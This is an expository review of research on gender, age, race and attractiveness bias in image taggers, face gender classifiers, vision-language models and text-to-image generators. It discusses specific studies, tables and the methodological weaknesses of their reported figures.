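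According to Biometric Update, the same tagger also missed women in 74% of the images that contained them, compared with 55% for men. It rarely reported people who weren't there. A researcher who used it on 100 pictures of women and 100 pictures of men would count roughly 27 women and 47 men, and would conclude that women made up 36% of the collection.

*Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes several kinds of harm, including stereotyping, that image taggers can do through the way they portray a group, even when nobody loses a job or a loan as a result. Pleasant tags such as "smiling" can contribute to stereotyping. Suppose a newspaper files 1,000 portraits of legislators under the tags that Google's system produced. A search for "official" would bring up mostly men, even if every tag on the women's portraits were accurate and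 kind. Checking the tags one portrait at a time would not reveal the harm, because it lies in the pattern across the collection.

Katzman and colleagues also warn that fixing one kind of harm can worsen another. For example, if a company stopped tagging gender, its system would no longer label women as men, but users would find it harder to notice that a collection contained hardly any women.

Researchers can test CLIP by measuring which descriptions it matches most closely to a picture. Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested nine CLIP-type models this way in a paper on whether such models sexually objectify women. The models associated anger and sadness more strongly with pictures of fully clothed women than of partly clothed women. A captioning program built on CLIP mentioned emotions less than half as often when the woman was partly clothed.

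One innocent explanation is that a caption has room for only a few details, so an unusual state of dress takes the place of the expression. This test used only pictures of women, so it can't show whether the same happens to men. Another of the experiments compared the two and found that pictures of female scientists, doctors and executives were more closely associated with sexual descriptions than pictures of men in the same professions. Limited caption space can't explain this result, because it came from comparing embeddings.

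The systems in these studies are now several years old. Current models write whole sentences about a picture, and nobody seems to have published an equivalent count of how often they comment on women's and men's looks. *FairLens* (2026) is a partial substitute, measuring how often models gave biased open-ended answers about people in hiring, legal and healthcare questions. The rate for GPT-5.2 was 1.0% to 2.5% depending on the subject, while the older Llama 3.2 Vision reached 21.5% in hiring. A low overall rate is encouraging, but this measure could miss the problem Schwemmer and colleagues found, because a description can be polite and correct and still mention a woman's hair where it would have mentioned a man's job.

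### Which women a gender classifier gets right

Other recognition systems assign a gender to each face. The researchers who counted women in LAION-5B used two of them, FairFace and DeepFace. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) tested whether these two and a third, InsightFace, work equally well on faces that fit beauty norms and faces that do not.

The faces came from two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, 2.1 and 3.5 Medium. Every prompt asked for a front photo of an Asian, Black or White woman or man, and most added one quality, such as "happy", "unhappy", "intelligent" or "unattractive". Each generator made 200 pictures per prompt, or 600 women and 600 men for each quality. Software cropped the pictures to the face, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the gender in the prompt.

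DeepFace was correct on 68.7% of the "happy" women from version 2.1 but on only 11.3% of the "unhappy" ones. It was correct on 64.0% of the "intelligent" women and 18.5% of the "unintelligent" ones. On men its accuracy never fell below 98.5%. The other two classifiers behaved differently:

| Classifier | Stable Diffusion version | Women, no quality named | Men, no quality named | "Unhappy" women |
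|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFace | 2.1 | 51.1% | 99.6% | 11.3% |
| DeepFace | 3.5 | 76.5% | 100% | 9.7% |
| InsightFace | 2.1 | 80.9% | 87.5% | 28.5% |
| InsightFace | 3.5 | 83.0% | 89.8% | 12.3% |
| FairFace | 2.1 | 96.8% | 98.9% | 91.3% |
| FairFace | 3.5 | 99.8% | 100% | 88.7% or more |

DeepFace's near-perfect accuracy on men is weak evidence that it can tell men from women, because a program that classified every face as male would also be right about every man. Half of the "unhappy" faces from version 2.1 were meant to be women, but DeepFace classified at least 93.6% of the whole set as men. It also classified more of the faces in the LAION-5B sample as male than FairFace did.

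Doh and colleagues describe all three classifiers as stable on men, but InsightFace's accuracy on men ranged from 72.5% to 98.8%. They also note that some classifiers were less accurate on men when the prompt named a positive quality, which helps to explain the result for women. If a classifier has learned that smooth, smiling, well-groomed faces are usually women's, adding those features to any face will make the classifier more likely to label it "woman". That makes the classifier more accurate on women and less accurate on men, and removing the features has the opposite effect. The classifiers may therefore be less accurate on unhappy women because they use good looks and cheerfulness as evidence that a face is female, rather than because unhappiness itself makes women harder to recognise.

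### Were the faces ambiguous?

The "true" gender in this study is only the word in the prompt. For "unhappy woman", Stable Diffusion might have generated a face that most people would take for a man's, in which case DeepFace's classification would have been reasonable.

FairFace classified the same pictures and was correct on 91.3% of the "unhappy" women from version 2.1, while DeepFace was wrong on 88.7% of them. FairFace must therefore have been right and DeepFace wrong on at least 80% of the pictures (91.3 + 88.7 − 100), or 480 of the 600. Those pictures contained enough evidence for FairFace to classify the face as a woman's, so ambiguous drawing is a poor explanation for DeepFace's errors on them, though it might explain the errors on pictures that FairFace also got wrong.

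The check isn't conclusive, because FairFace may pick up faint cues left by the generator that people would miss. Having a few people label the 600 faces would settle the question with little effort.

It is also uncertain which feature of the faces misled the classifiers. "Unhappy" describes a mood, and Doh and colleagues found these pictures the most caricatured of all. In version 3.5 the "unhappy" women also looked older, less groomed and without make-up, so expression, age and styling all changed together. A classifier trained on a collection like LAION-5B, where happy faces tend to be women's and angry ones men's, could easily learn to treat a frown as a sign of a man without learning anything about beauty.

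Prompts that name looks directly are a better test of whether attractiveness affects recognition. *When Algorithms Play Favorites* (2025), an earlier study of pictures from version 2.1, reported that InsightFace correctly classified 94.6% of "attractive" women and 73.0% of "unattractive" ones. The gap of about 22 percentage points is smaller than the 56-point gap between "happy" and "unhappy" women for the same classifier and generator. Expression probably affects accuracy more than attractiveness does, though attractiveness still matters.

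With pictures from version 3.5 of the image generator, InsightFace's accuracy on "unattractive" women fell to 49.2%. Among Black women it fell from 53.0% with the older version to 10.0% with the newer one. DeepFace's accuracy on "unintelligent" women, however, rose from 18.5% to 65.0%. Both the generator and the faces it draws for each word changed between versions, so these comparisons can't show that the classifiers are getting worse on real people.

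### Hair and make-up in real photographs

Photographs of real people avoid the uncertainty about the label. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2018) used 1,204 official pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries to investigate why commercial gender classifiers made most of their mistakes on dark-skinned women, a pattern shown in earlier work.

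They tested IBM's commercial classifier and a simpler one of their own, which they trained on about 163,000 pictures from CelebA. These are the shares each classifier got wrong:

| Group | IBM's classifier | Classifier trained on CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Dark-skinned women | 17.5% | 29.5% |
| Light-skinned women | 1.5% | 13.2% |
| Dark-skinned men | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| Light-skinned men | 0.5% | 2.5% |

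The classifier trained on celebrities made about five times as many mistakes on light-skinned women as on light-skinned men. The network is small, and its design may partly explain its overall error rate, but a weak design alone would not obviously produce so many more mistakes on women than on men.

Skin colour itself had little effect on IBM's gender classifier. When Muthukumar and colleagues lightened only the skin in pictures of dark-skinned women, the classifier's scores hardly changed. Hair length seemed to explain the errors better. The classifier was correct on 92% of dark-skinned women with long hair and 75% of those with short hair, and 29 of the 33 dark-skinned women it misclassified had short hair. The corresponding figures for light-skinned women, 99.5% and 90%, cannot be quite right. Since 46% of these women were in the short-haired group, those figures would put overall accuracy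 for light-skinned women at about 95%, not the reported 98.5%.

Muthukumar and colleagues cropped the pictures so that no hair was visible and trained new classifiers on the faces alone. These were still correct on more than 95% of light-skinned women but only 75 to 82% of dark-skinned women in the better of two versions, so hair length did not fully explain the gap either.

Muthukumar and colleagues then looked for the smallest part of each picture that alone made the CelebA-trained classifier give the same answer. For women, this was usually the lips, eyes and cheeks, and the lips often looked pink or red. For men, it was the nose and forehead. They suggest that the classifier may have learned this from celebrities, who wear more noticeable make-up in photographs than most people do. They add that a dataset can contain equal numbers of women and men and still show only "stereotypical females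 and males from the celebrity population".

The media convention of showing women in make-up could do practical damage when classifiers are trained on celebrity photographs. A classifier may learn to treat lipstick as evidence that a face is female, and then misclassify a member of parliament who isn't wearing any. The photographs do show women made up, but the effects on the classifier are inferred. Muthukumar and colleagues changed skin colour experimentally but did not change make-up, and women's lips and cheeks differ from men's in shape as well as colour, so a classifier could use those features without relying on make-up. A straightforward follow-up would compare error rates for women with and without visible lipstick in the same set of parliamentary portraits.

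An experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues altered other features directly. According to the summary in *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021), gender classifiers made biased errors in response to hair length, age and facial hair, but not skin colour. The age effect is particularly relevant because women in the training collections are younger than the men. A classifier trained on such data could learn to treat lines and grey hair as weak statistical evidence that a face is male.

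Make-up has also affected how well programs match a photograph to a particular person, which is a different task from guessing gender. *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2020) describes a study of 24 Japanese women photographed without make-up, with light make-up and with heavy make-up. Matching worked best with light make-up, next best with none and worst with heavy make-up. With so few women, the ranking may not hold elsewhere. If it does, a more polished appearance does not always make a woman easier for these programs to match.

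### Beauty filters and judgements of character

People tend to assume that good-looking strangers have unrelated virtues such as intelligence or honesty, a bias psychologists call the attractiveness halo. Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (*Beauty and the Bias*, 2025) tested for the same bias in seven multimodal language models, which take a picture and a written question together.

The researchers used portraits of the 462 people whom human raters had judged in the team's earlier work. Everyone wears the same clothes and a neutral expression, against a plain background. Each person appears in two pictures, the original photograph and a copy altered by a popular selfie app's beauty filter. Human raters had found 96.1% of the people more attractive with the filter and none less attractive. Comparing two pictures of the same person removes most of the differences that complicate other studies,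 such as class, dress and lighting.

Gulati and colleagues wrote 91 questions, each with two possible answers. Of these, 39 were about jobs, such as doctor or nurse, 41 about traits, such as confident or insecure, and 11 about circumstances such as wealth. A typical prompt began "Make your best estimate" and allowed no neutral answer. Models often favour whichever option comes first, so each question appeared in four different orders, and the researchers repeated each version three times. The score for picture $x$ on question $i$ is the share of the twelve answers that matched the stereotyped option:

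$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{\text{number of stereotyped answers}}{12}.$$

Gulati and colleagues counted a question as affected by attractiveness if the scores for the filtered and unfiltered pictures differed significantly ($p < 0.01$). In the detailed results, this was true of 83.8% of questions on average, ranging from 79.1% for Phi 3.5 to 90.1% for DeepSeek's model (which is unrelated to the DeepFace classifier). The abstract gives the average as 86.2%, but 83.8% is probably correct because it matches the average of the figures for the seven models.

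This percentage is the share of questions on which the researchers detected some effect, not the share of answers that changed. With 462 pictures in each group, a difference of roughly 0.17 standard deviations, which most people would call small, would be statistically significant. A model could therefore be "affected by attractiveness" on nearly every question and still give most individuals the same answer with and without the filter.

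Thirty-three of the trait questions set a good quality against its opposite, such as trustworthy against untrustworthy. Across the seven models, the filter had a significant effect on an average of 92.6% of these questions (the abstract gives 94.8%), or about 214 results in total. The filtered picture received the more favourable answer in all but four of them. This consistent direction is more impressive than the number of effects, because random noise would have produced favourable and unfavourable shifts in roughly equal numbers.

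### Beauty, youth or both?

The filter changed answers more for women than for men in all seven models. This fits the convention that looks matter more to a woman's worth, and human raters had shown the same difference with the same faces. The filter might also have altered women's faces more than men's. At least 25 people rated the attractiveness of every picture, so a researcher could test this by checking whether the models' answers still changed more for women after allowing for how much each face's rating had risen.

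On the 19 questions about jobs that people associate with one gender, the models also answered differently for women and men in 93.2% of cases, and every significant difference followed the stereotype. In five of the seven models, the gap between answers for women and men across all 91 questions was larger with the beauty filter than without it.

The results for age are less consistent. A person's age group affected the answers to 69.2% of the questions, and the filter tended to affect middle-aged people more than older people. Its effect on young people did not differ significantly from its effect on either of the other groups. These comparisons use only 162 of the 462 people, because the other portraits show adults of similar ages.

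Gulati and colleagues point out that beauty filters also make people look younger. A model biased toward youth but not beauty could produce some of the same results, particularly for middle-aged faces. The experiment shows that the models respond to the filter's changes, but it can't separate the effect of beauty from the effect of youth.

In *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) tried to separate such features by changing one at a time. They used Google's Imagen 4 to generate 500 faces with natural skin texture and no make-up or glasses. They then used an editing program to make about 50 versions of each face, adding things like red lipstick, acne, a tattoo or a business suit. Six open models answered 25 two-choice questions similar to those in *Beauty and the Bias*. Two of the models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL, are newer than any that Gulati and colleagues tested.

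Age and body type affected the answers most. Kolli and colleagues calculated how often each group received the favourable answer. The standard deviation of those rates averaged 7.5 percentage points across age groups, 6.9 across body types, 3.8 across ethnic groups and 3.0 between women and men. Elderly and obese faces received less favourable answers. Make-up raised the share of favourable answers by about 3.7 percentage points. Red lipstick helped young faces slightly more than elderly ones (7.1 points against 5.9), whereas smart clothes helped elderly faces about twice as much as young ones.

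These effects appeared mainly in questions about appearance and status. Changing a face's styling raised "stylish" answers by 24 percentage points on average and "wealthy" answers by 11, but hardly changed "honest", "loyal" or "trustworthy" answers. That seems to contradict the halo that Gulati and colleagues found. This may be partly because Gulati and colleagues counted any detectable shift, however small, while Kolli and colleagues averaged the size of the shifts. The Kolli average also combines flattering changes with unflattering ones such as acne and messy hair, which would partly cancel out. The two studies are compatible if beauty has a small effect on judgements of moral character and a much larger effect on judgements of wealth and taste.

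Imagen 4 generated every face in *StylisticBias*, so the measured age penalty depends partly on how it depicts old people. If its elderly women look more tired or poorer than real ones, some of the measured bias comes from Imagen 4 rather than the models being tested. The main results also report age and gender separately, so they show that models judge older faces less favourably, but not whether the penalty is larger for women, as the double standard of ageing predicts.

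There is some evidence that newer models react less. Kolli and colleagues found that effects on questions about status and appearance were 42% smaller in Gemma 4 than in Gemma 3, and effects on questions about personality were up to 58% smaller. The pattern across questions was still much the same, with a correlation of 0.75 between the two models' results.

### What is known about the commercial models

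All the models in these two studies are open models that researchers can run on their own computers, and the largest in *Beauty and the Bias* has 13 billion parameters. Gulati and colleagues left out commercial models partly because the portraits' licences forbid sending them to a company's servers. They also found that GPT-4's safeguards often stopped it from answering questions about a picture of a single face. Published audits of commercial models have varied race and gender, or measured which faces fit a description. None has changed a real person's attractiveness while holding everything else fixed, so it is still unknown whether commercial models have an equally strong halo effect.

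In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models. They edited only the face in 48 real photographs of people at work, eight for each of six occupations, to produce ten combinations of race and gender while keeping approximate age the same. A model then compared two versions of one photograph and chose which person appeared to earn more, seemed better educated, or would be more comfortable to approach.

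The models tended to choose men as the higher earners and women as the safer people to approach. GPT-5 and Gemini also tended to choose men as the better educated. Chen and colleagues presented each pair twice, in opposite orders, and discarded about 19% of the comparisons, mostly because the model refused to answer.

These models therefore rated a woman dressed as a chief executive in a chief executive's office as less well paid than a man in the same clothes and office. This matches the media conventions that link men with authority. It also matches the labour market, where men earn more than women on average, so the models may have learned a true statistic and applied it to individuals. One of Google's image models produced the edits and may have made the women more or less attractive than the men, which Chen and colleagues did not measure.

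In *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) tested three more recent commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, and the open model Qwen3-VL 235B. Their method has a model gradually build the face that best fits a word, such as "trustworthy". An image generator has ten sliders that each change one feature, such as smiling or glasses. In each of 2,000 rounds, the program moves one slider to a random position and shows the model the old face and the new one. The model picks the face that fits the word better, and the next round starts from that face.

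The mathematics is the same as for reward models. If $\ell(z)$ is the score that a model implicitly gives to slider settings $z$, and its choices follow the usual formula for comparing two scores, then over many rounds the program will visit each setting with probability

$$\pi(z) \propto e^{\ell(z)}.$$

Sliders run from 0 to 1, so a feature that makes no difference has a median position of 0.5. All four models tended to select lower positions on a slider labelled "Masculine/Receding Hairline" when choosing attractive, trustworthy, intelligent and hardworking faces. On the "Feminine" slider, three of the four tended to select higher positions for attractive and trustworthy faces, but all four tended to select slightly lower positions for intelligent faces.

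These results partly match the conventions, since femininity was associated with beauty and trustworthiness but not with intelligence. The receding hairline fits less well, because Sontag's account suggests that a sign of male maturity should make a face look more intelligent, and this one made it look less so. But the slider changes masculinity and hair loss together, and software wrote its label, so it isn't a clean test of male ageing. Glasses had a much stronger effect than either slider and were the main feature that made a face look intelligent or hardworking.

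Cherep and colleagues also tried asking for ratings and for choices between faces that differed on one fixed slider. These simpler methods showed smaller differences, so an audit that relies on direct questions may underestimate bias. Their own method is limited to faces the generator can produce, and it does not test what a model would do with a real application form.

Judgements about faces matter most when they affect a decision. The commercial models in the study by Grandas and colleagues rated faces, which isn't the same as rejecting a candidate. Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Blinded by Context*, came closer to a real decision by giving models hypothetical job applications, and found that adding irrelevant material, such as pictures from social media, could substantially change the evaluations. They use "halo effect" for any such influence, whether or not it comes from looks. Researchers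 could test whether a better-looking candidate gets the interview by adding the filtered and unfiltered versions of one person's portrait to otherwise identical applications.

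## What do image generators show when beauty is not requested?

A prompt that doesn't mention looks is a better test of an image generator's defaults than one that asks for "a beautiful woman". If the prompt asks for beauty, a beautiful result shows only that the generator followed the prompt.

Researchers can test whom a generator draws with a prompt that leaves gender open, such as "a person", and how it draws a Black woman with a prompt that specifies her gender and race. A generator can do well on one test and badly on the other. Neither test shows where a default came from, because a company may change the prompt before the model receives it.

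### Neutral faces in two versions of Stable Diffusion

Doh and colleagues gave gender classifiers faces from a set of 26,400, half generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 and half by 3.5 Medium, with 200 for each prompt. Every prompt except the neutral ones included an adjective from one of five pairs of opposites, such as "attractive" and "unattractive".

Doh and colleagues did not define attractiveness themselves. They used each generator's own "attractive" and "unattractive" faces as reference points and measured which of the two its other faces resembled more. For a given gender and race, the score is

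$$L = \text{average distance to "unattractive" faces} - \text{average distance to "attractive" faces},$$

where the distances are between embeddings. A positive score means that the faces are closer to the "attractive" ones.

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose a neutral face is at (0, 0), two "attractive" faces are at (3, 0) and two "unattractive" faces are at (−5, 0). The average distances from the neutral face are 3 for the "attractive" faces and 5 for the "unattractive" ones, so $L = 5 - 3 = 2$. If the "unattractive" faces are instead at (−3, 4) and (−3, −4), each is still 5 away and $L$ is still 2, but their centre is now at (−3, 0), as far from the neutral face as the "attractive" pair. $L$ can therefore be positive just because the "unattractive" faces are more varied. This could matter because Doh and colleagues saw a wider range of ages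 among faces with negative adjectives.

In both versions, "happy", "intelligent", "sociable" and "trustworthy" faces were closer to the "attractive" ones, and their opposites were closer to the "unattractive" ones. Neutral faces in 2.1 were mostly closer to "unattractive". *When Algorithms Play Favorites*, an earlier study of 2.1, found the same for all six groups by measuring distances between the groups' centres, which avoids the problem of variety. In 3.5, however, neutral women were closer to "attractive".

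Doh and colleagues give exact figures for a second measure, which uses correlations between embeddings instead of distances. Positive values again mean closer to "attractive". They calculated it with CLIP and with ArcFace, a model trained to recognise individual faces. These are the results for neutral faces from version 3.5:

| Group | CLIP | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| White women | +0.021 | +0.073 |
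| Black women | +0.006 | +0.049 |
| Asian women | +0.003 | +0.068 |
| White men | Below zero | +0.014 |
| Black men | Below zero | +0.012 |
| Asian men | Below zero | −0.011 |

With both CLIP and ArcFace, women were further towards "attractive" than men of the same race. With CLIP, all the men remained closer to "unattractive", whereas with ArcFace the White and Black men had also moved slightly towards "attractive". This may be because ArcFace learned to tell individuals apart and so responds less to grooming and styling than CLIP does.

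Some of these shifts are tiny, and their very small p-values are weak evidence because the 40,000 pairs made by comparing 200 faces with 200 others reuse the same faces and are not independent. The test for the correlation measure also covered only shifts towards "attractive". Doh and colleagues describe the neutral defaults in version 2.1 as weak and non-significant, yet some groups had values as low as −0.068 with CLIP and −0.088 with ArcFace. These are shifts away from "attractive", which the test was not designed to detect, and each is larger than any shift towards "attractive" measured with the same model in version 3.5.

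Faces of both women and men also looked younger in version 3.5, according to FairFace's age estimates. Version 2.1 produced faces with a wider range of ages, and only some of the women it generated from neutral prompts wore make-up. Doh and colleagues acknowledge that the age estimates may be biased and that no human judged how attractive the faces were.

### Are the faces more attractive than real ones?

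Alvero and colleagues gave 27 image generators prompts that combined a race or nationality, a sex and an occupation, such as a Nigerian female doctor, and never mentioned looks. Then 550 American adults used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate a sample of the generated faces and of photographs of real people. An oval crop hid the hair, clothes and background in each image.

The photographs averaged 3.10, and all 23 generators with at least ten rated pictures scored higher, by 0.34 to 2.06 points. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium averaged 3.99, but the sample included only four pictures from version 2.1, so the ratings can't show whether people saw the change that Doh and colleagues measured.

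Alvero and colleagues also scored many more faces with the three attractiveness models described earlier, trained on SCUT-FBP5500, MEBeauty and CelebA. On average, faces from version 2.1 scored 0.94 standard deviations above photographs, and those from 3.5 Medium 0.98. The two versions hardly differ on this scale, but the averages combine women and men and could hide opposite changes. A face can evidently resemble a generator's own "unattractive" pictures and still score well above an ordinary photograph.

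For the commercial generators, people and software often disagreed:

| Generator | Average human rating | Software score relative to photographs, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | 5.16 | +1.15 |
| GPT Image 2 | 4.91 | +0.65 |
| Midjourney v6 | 4.07 | +0.88 |
| Midjourney v7 | 4.67 | +0.77 |
| Midjourney v8 | 4.72 | +0.36 |
| Grok Imagine | 4.62 | +0.43 |
| Grok Image | 3.68 | −0.22 |
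| Nano Banana 2 | 3.71 | −0.01 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 3.47 | −0.52 |

The software rated Midjourney's faces as more ordinary with each version, while people rated them as more attractive. Alvero and colleagues suggest that models trained on real photographs may fail to capture what people like about newer synthetic faces, though they did not test this. The human ratings are the better evidence because the question is what people find attractive. However, they cover only 20 to 59 pictures per commercial generator, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little.

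Part of the generated faces' advantage over photographs may come from their youth. Alvero and colleagues compared the averages without matching the faces by age, and most of the photographs in their full comparison came from FairFace's training collection, which covers people of all ages. A fairer test would compare generated faces in their thirties with photographs of people in their thirties.

It is also unclear whether generators beautify women more than men. Of the faces from prompts for women, 37% scored above the median professional fashion model, compared with 23% of all faces. But the scores are averages from two rating systems, and the one trained on MEBeauty rates women nearly one standard deviation above men, so it would produce a gap like this even if generators beautified both equally.

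Comparing generated people with photographed people of the same gender avoids the problem. Alvero and colleagues did this to check that sexual attraction did not explain their results. Women attracted to men rated generated women 1.37 points above photographed women, while men attracted to women rated generated men 0.85 points above photographed men. This suggests that generators flatter women more than men, but the raters were different people, and one group may have used more of the scale.

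Developers have a commercial reason to keep faces attractive. Public leaderboards rank generators by asking visitors which of two pictures they prefer. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* simulated such a ranking from its volunteers' choices. Attractive generated faces finished 124 points ahead of less attractive real photographs, which corresponds to winning about two in three comparisons. When the real photographs were more attractive, they led by only 12 points, but the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller.

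### Race and country

Among the prompts that named a race or nationality, those for Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian people produced the faces with the three lowest average scores under all three attractiveness models, with Nigerian faces last each time. The highest-scoring group varied by model. White faces scored highest under the model trained on SCUT-FBP5500, and Korean faces scored highest under the one trained on MEBeauty.

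The scoring models have racial biases of their own, but these don't fully explain the order. The model trained on SCUT-FBP5500 scored White faces 0.23 points above Black ones in photographs of real people, but the gap was 0.61 points in generated images.

Naming a nationality instead of a broader group in the prompt also changed the scores. Korean faces scored higher than East Asian ones, while Mexican faces scored lower than Hispanic or Latino ones and Indian faces lower than South Asian ones. Alvero and colleagues wrote all their prompts in English, so their results don't show what a user writing in Korean or Hausa would see.

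### How young is the default person?

Dinkar and colleagues also asked people to judge age. They wrote 1,496 prompts and ran each through two generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Freepik's F-Lite, both as written and after a language model had expanded it. This produced 5,984 images. Sixty women and non-binary people in Britain, aged 20 to 35, rated 1,200 of them, with three people judging each image.

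The raters judged 74% of the images to show someone aged 18 to 34, an age range that includes fewer than a third of British adults. They placed 86.5% in the three lightest of six skin types. The raters agreed with each other fairly well on both age and skin type.

These percentages include results from positive and negative prompts as well as neutral ones. Dinkar and colleagues used equal numbers of each, based on how GPT-4 had classified the adjectives. "A woman with a straight nose" was positive and "a non-binary person with large ears" was negative. Even the neutral prompts named a feature, as in "a woman with narrow lips", so they specified more about appearance than "a woman" would.

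The kind of adjective had no significant overall effect on how old people looked, so flattering prompts probably don't explain why the faces looked young. The ratings also didn't differ significantly between the two generators, or between the short prompts and the language models' expanded descriptions. These descriptions therefore don't seem to have added much to the bias, though a small effect could have gone undetected.

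Sometimes the default appeared even when the prompt ruled it out. Some of the images for "a man with deep wrinkles" showed men with no visible wrinkles, and the women generated from prompts for "narrow lips" arguably had full ones. Dinkar and colleagues offer these as examples, but their ratings of how well images matched prompts did not clearly show that generators tend to leave out unflattering features in general.

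Their comparisons between genders need checking because some may be reversed. For instance, they report that women from positive prompts unexpectedly looked more "exaggeratedly ugly" than people from neutral prompts. The statsmodels routine they used normally subtracts the first group's average from the second's, but their text interprets the differences the other way round. If their table keeps the routine's usual order, this result reverses and makes more sense, as does their finding that non-binary people from negative prompts looked younger than women. Publishing each group's average would show which interpretation is correct.

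Two commercial generators also drew young adults when the prompt did not describe the person. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, made 3,200 images with four prompts: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". DeepFace estimated an average age of 26.5 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and 31.7 for OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. It classified more than 96% of the people as White.

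The two generators had opposite defaults for gender. DeepFace classified 93.7% of Google's people as women and 70.6% of OpenAI's as men. OpenAI's result depended heavily on the wording:

| Prompt | Women, GPT Image 1.5 | Average age, GPT Image 1.5 | Women, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Average age, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A human being" | 0.8% | 33.7 | 86.5% | 24.1 |
| "An individual" | 8.0% | 32.9 | 89.8% | 25.3 |
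| "A person" | 36.2% | 31.2 | 99.0% | 28.1 |
| "Someone" | 72.5% | 29.0 | 99.5% | 28.5 |

With OpenAI's generator, the average age for each prompt falls steadily as the share of women rises. If gender alone explained the fall, its women would be about six years younger than its men, close to the gap among actors in the IMDb pictures. But with Google's generator, age rises with the share of women, so the wording of the prompt must affect age in other ways too. The averages for each prompt therefore can't show whether the generated women are younger than the men. Balestri has made the images public, so anyone could estimate the ages of the women and men separately.

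Balestri also noticed that the women often wore blush and other visible make-up, and the men less often. Balestri judged this by looking through the images and did not count.

None of these studies measured whether generators tend to produce thin bodies. Alvero and colleagues estimated how heavy each face looked, but only to adjust their racial comparisons. Dinkar and colleagues requested full-length pictures but did not ask their raters about body shape.

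### Men in most of the jobs

Prompts that name an occupation often produce too few women. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion. Their five prompt templates, such as "a photo of a surgeon", did not specify gender. DeepFace classified 76.4% of the people as men.

The choice of occupations does not explain the excess of men. In American labour statistics, ten of the occupations were mostly male and ten were mostly female or close to balanced, and the average across all 20 was about 50% women. Women make up 48% of American scientists but only 1 to 18% of the scientists in the images, depending on the version. They make up 92% of hair stylists but 31% of those in Stable Diffusion XL's images.

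DeepFace may have inflated the share of men. In tests by Doh and colleagues, it classified about half of the neutral women from Stable Diffusion 2.1 as men. If it misclassified women at the same rate in Gupta and Brown's study, the 77% men they found for version 2.1 would correspond to a true share of only about 56%. Such a large error is unlikely, because one of them checked 50 images and disagreed with DeepFace on two, while that error rate would have produced about eleven disagreements. Two disagreements in 50 are still compatible with a true error rate of up to 14%. Even if every error at that rate were a woman classified as a man, men would make up about 63% of the images.

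The share of men rose from 77.0% in version 1.5 to 77.3% in 2.1 and 81.0% in XL, then fell to 70.1% in 3 Medium. Version 3 Medium drew more female teachers and social workers than the earlier versions, but 98% of its pilots were men, compared with 80 to 88% in the earlier versions. Gupta and Brown did not test version 3.5.

### How women can be both scarce and beautified

Too few women and too much beauty may sound like opposite biases, but they concern different quantities. The share of all pictures that show a young woman is

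$$P(\text{young woman}) = P(\text{woman}) \times P(\text{young} \mid \text{woman}).$$

One factor on the right can be low while the other is high. Gupta and Brown measured the first. Doh and colleagues specified gender in the prompt, so their results cover only how women look when a generator draws them.

Suppose that 100 generated pictures of scientists show 90 men, half of whom look under 40, and 10 women, 9 of whom look under 40. If the developer raises the number of women to 50 without changing how the generator draws them, 45 of them will look under 40, so users will see many more female scientists but few older ones. In film, too, women had 38% of the speaking parts in Lauzen's count for 2025, and most of the major female characters were under 40.

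Image generators may also style women and men differently, regardless of how many women appear. In the uncropped pictures from both versions of Stable Diffusion, Doh and colleagues saw bare necks, shoulders and cleavage more often on women, whatever adjective the prompt contained. Software that detects sexual content also flagged the women's pictures more often. That software may rate a woman's bare shoulders as more sexual than a man's, so the flags are weaker evidence than a direct count of what people were wearing.

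Gupta and Brown do not report the ages of women and men within each occupation. They could estimate these from the images they already have, because DeepFace estimates age as well as gender.

### What developers add to the prompt

Some common advice from developers could strengthen the beauty default. A negative prompt works by making the model predict the noise in a picture twice at every step, once using the user's prompt and once using the list of things to avoid. The program then combines the two predictions:

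$$\text{final prediction} = n_{\text{avoid}} + g\,(n_{\text{prompt}} - n_{\text{avoid}}).$$

At a typical $g$ of about 7, the picture moves strongly away from what the model would draw for the words on the list. If the list includes "ugly", every picture moves away from the images that people on the web captioned with that word.

Some words on these lists target technical faults, such as extra limbs, but others concerned Dinkar and colleagues. The list suggested for one generator, Realistic Vision, includes "ugly" and "dehydrated", and Freepik's list for F-Lite includes "disfigured face". These lists can't explain the results above for Stable Diffusion, because neither Dinkar and colleagues nor Gupta and Brown used negative prompts.

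Developers also add text to prompts to make the pictures more diverse. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, Hammad and Sowah (2025) used 30 prompts, nearly all of them occupations, and made 50 images per prompt with each of the four generators. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 produced more women than men for 28 of the 30 prompts. Of its surgeons, 82% were women, while 82 to 100% of the surgeons from each of the other three generators were men.

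OpenAI's system produced far more female surgeons, pilots and chief executives than there are in reality, probably because it rewrote every prompt before generating the image. The rewriting seems to have replaced one skew with another. It turned "A Doctor" into a long description of a South Asian woman in a clinic. When Hammad and Sowah added an instruction not to change the prompt, the system rewrote it anyway, this time as a Middle Eastern man.

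Meta's generator, Emu, seemed to take the user's country into account. When a request for a politician came from a Pakistani phone number, 86% of the images included a Pakistani flag, and the same request from a Ghanaian number produced Ghanaian flags. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people in February 2024, after it had produced pictures of Black men as Nazis.

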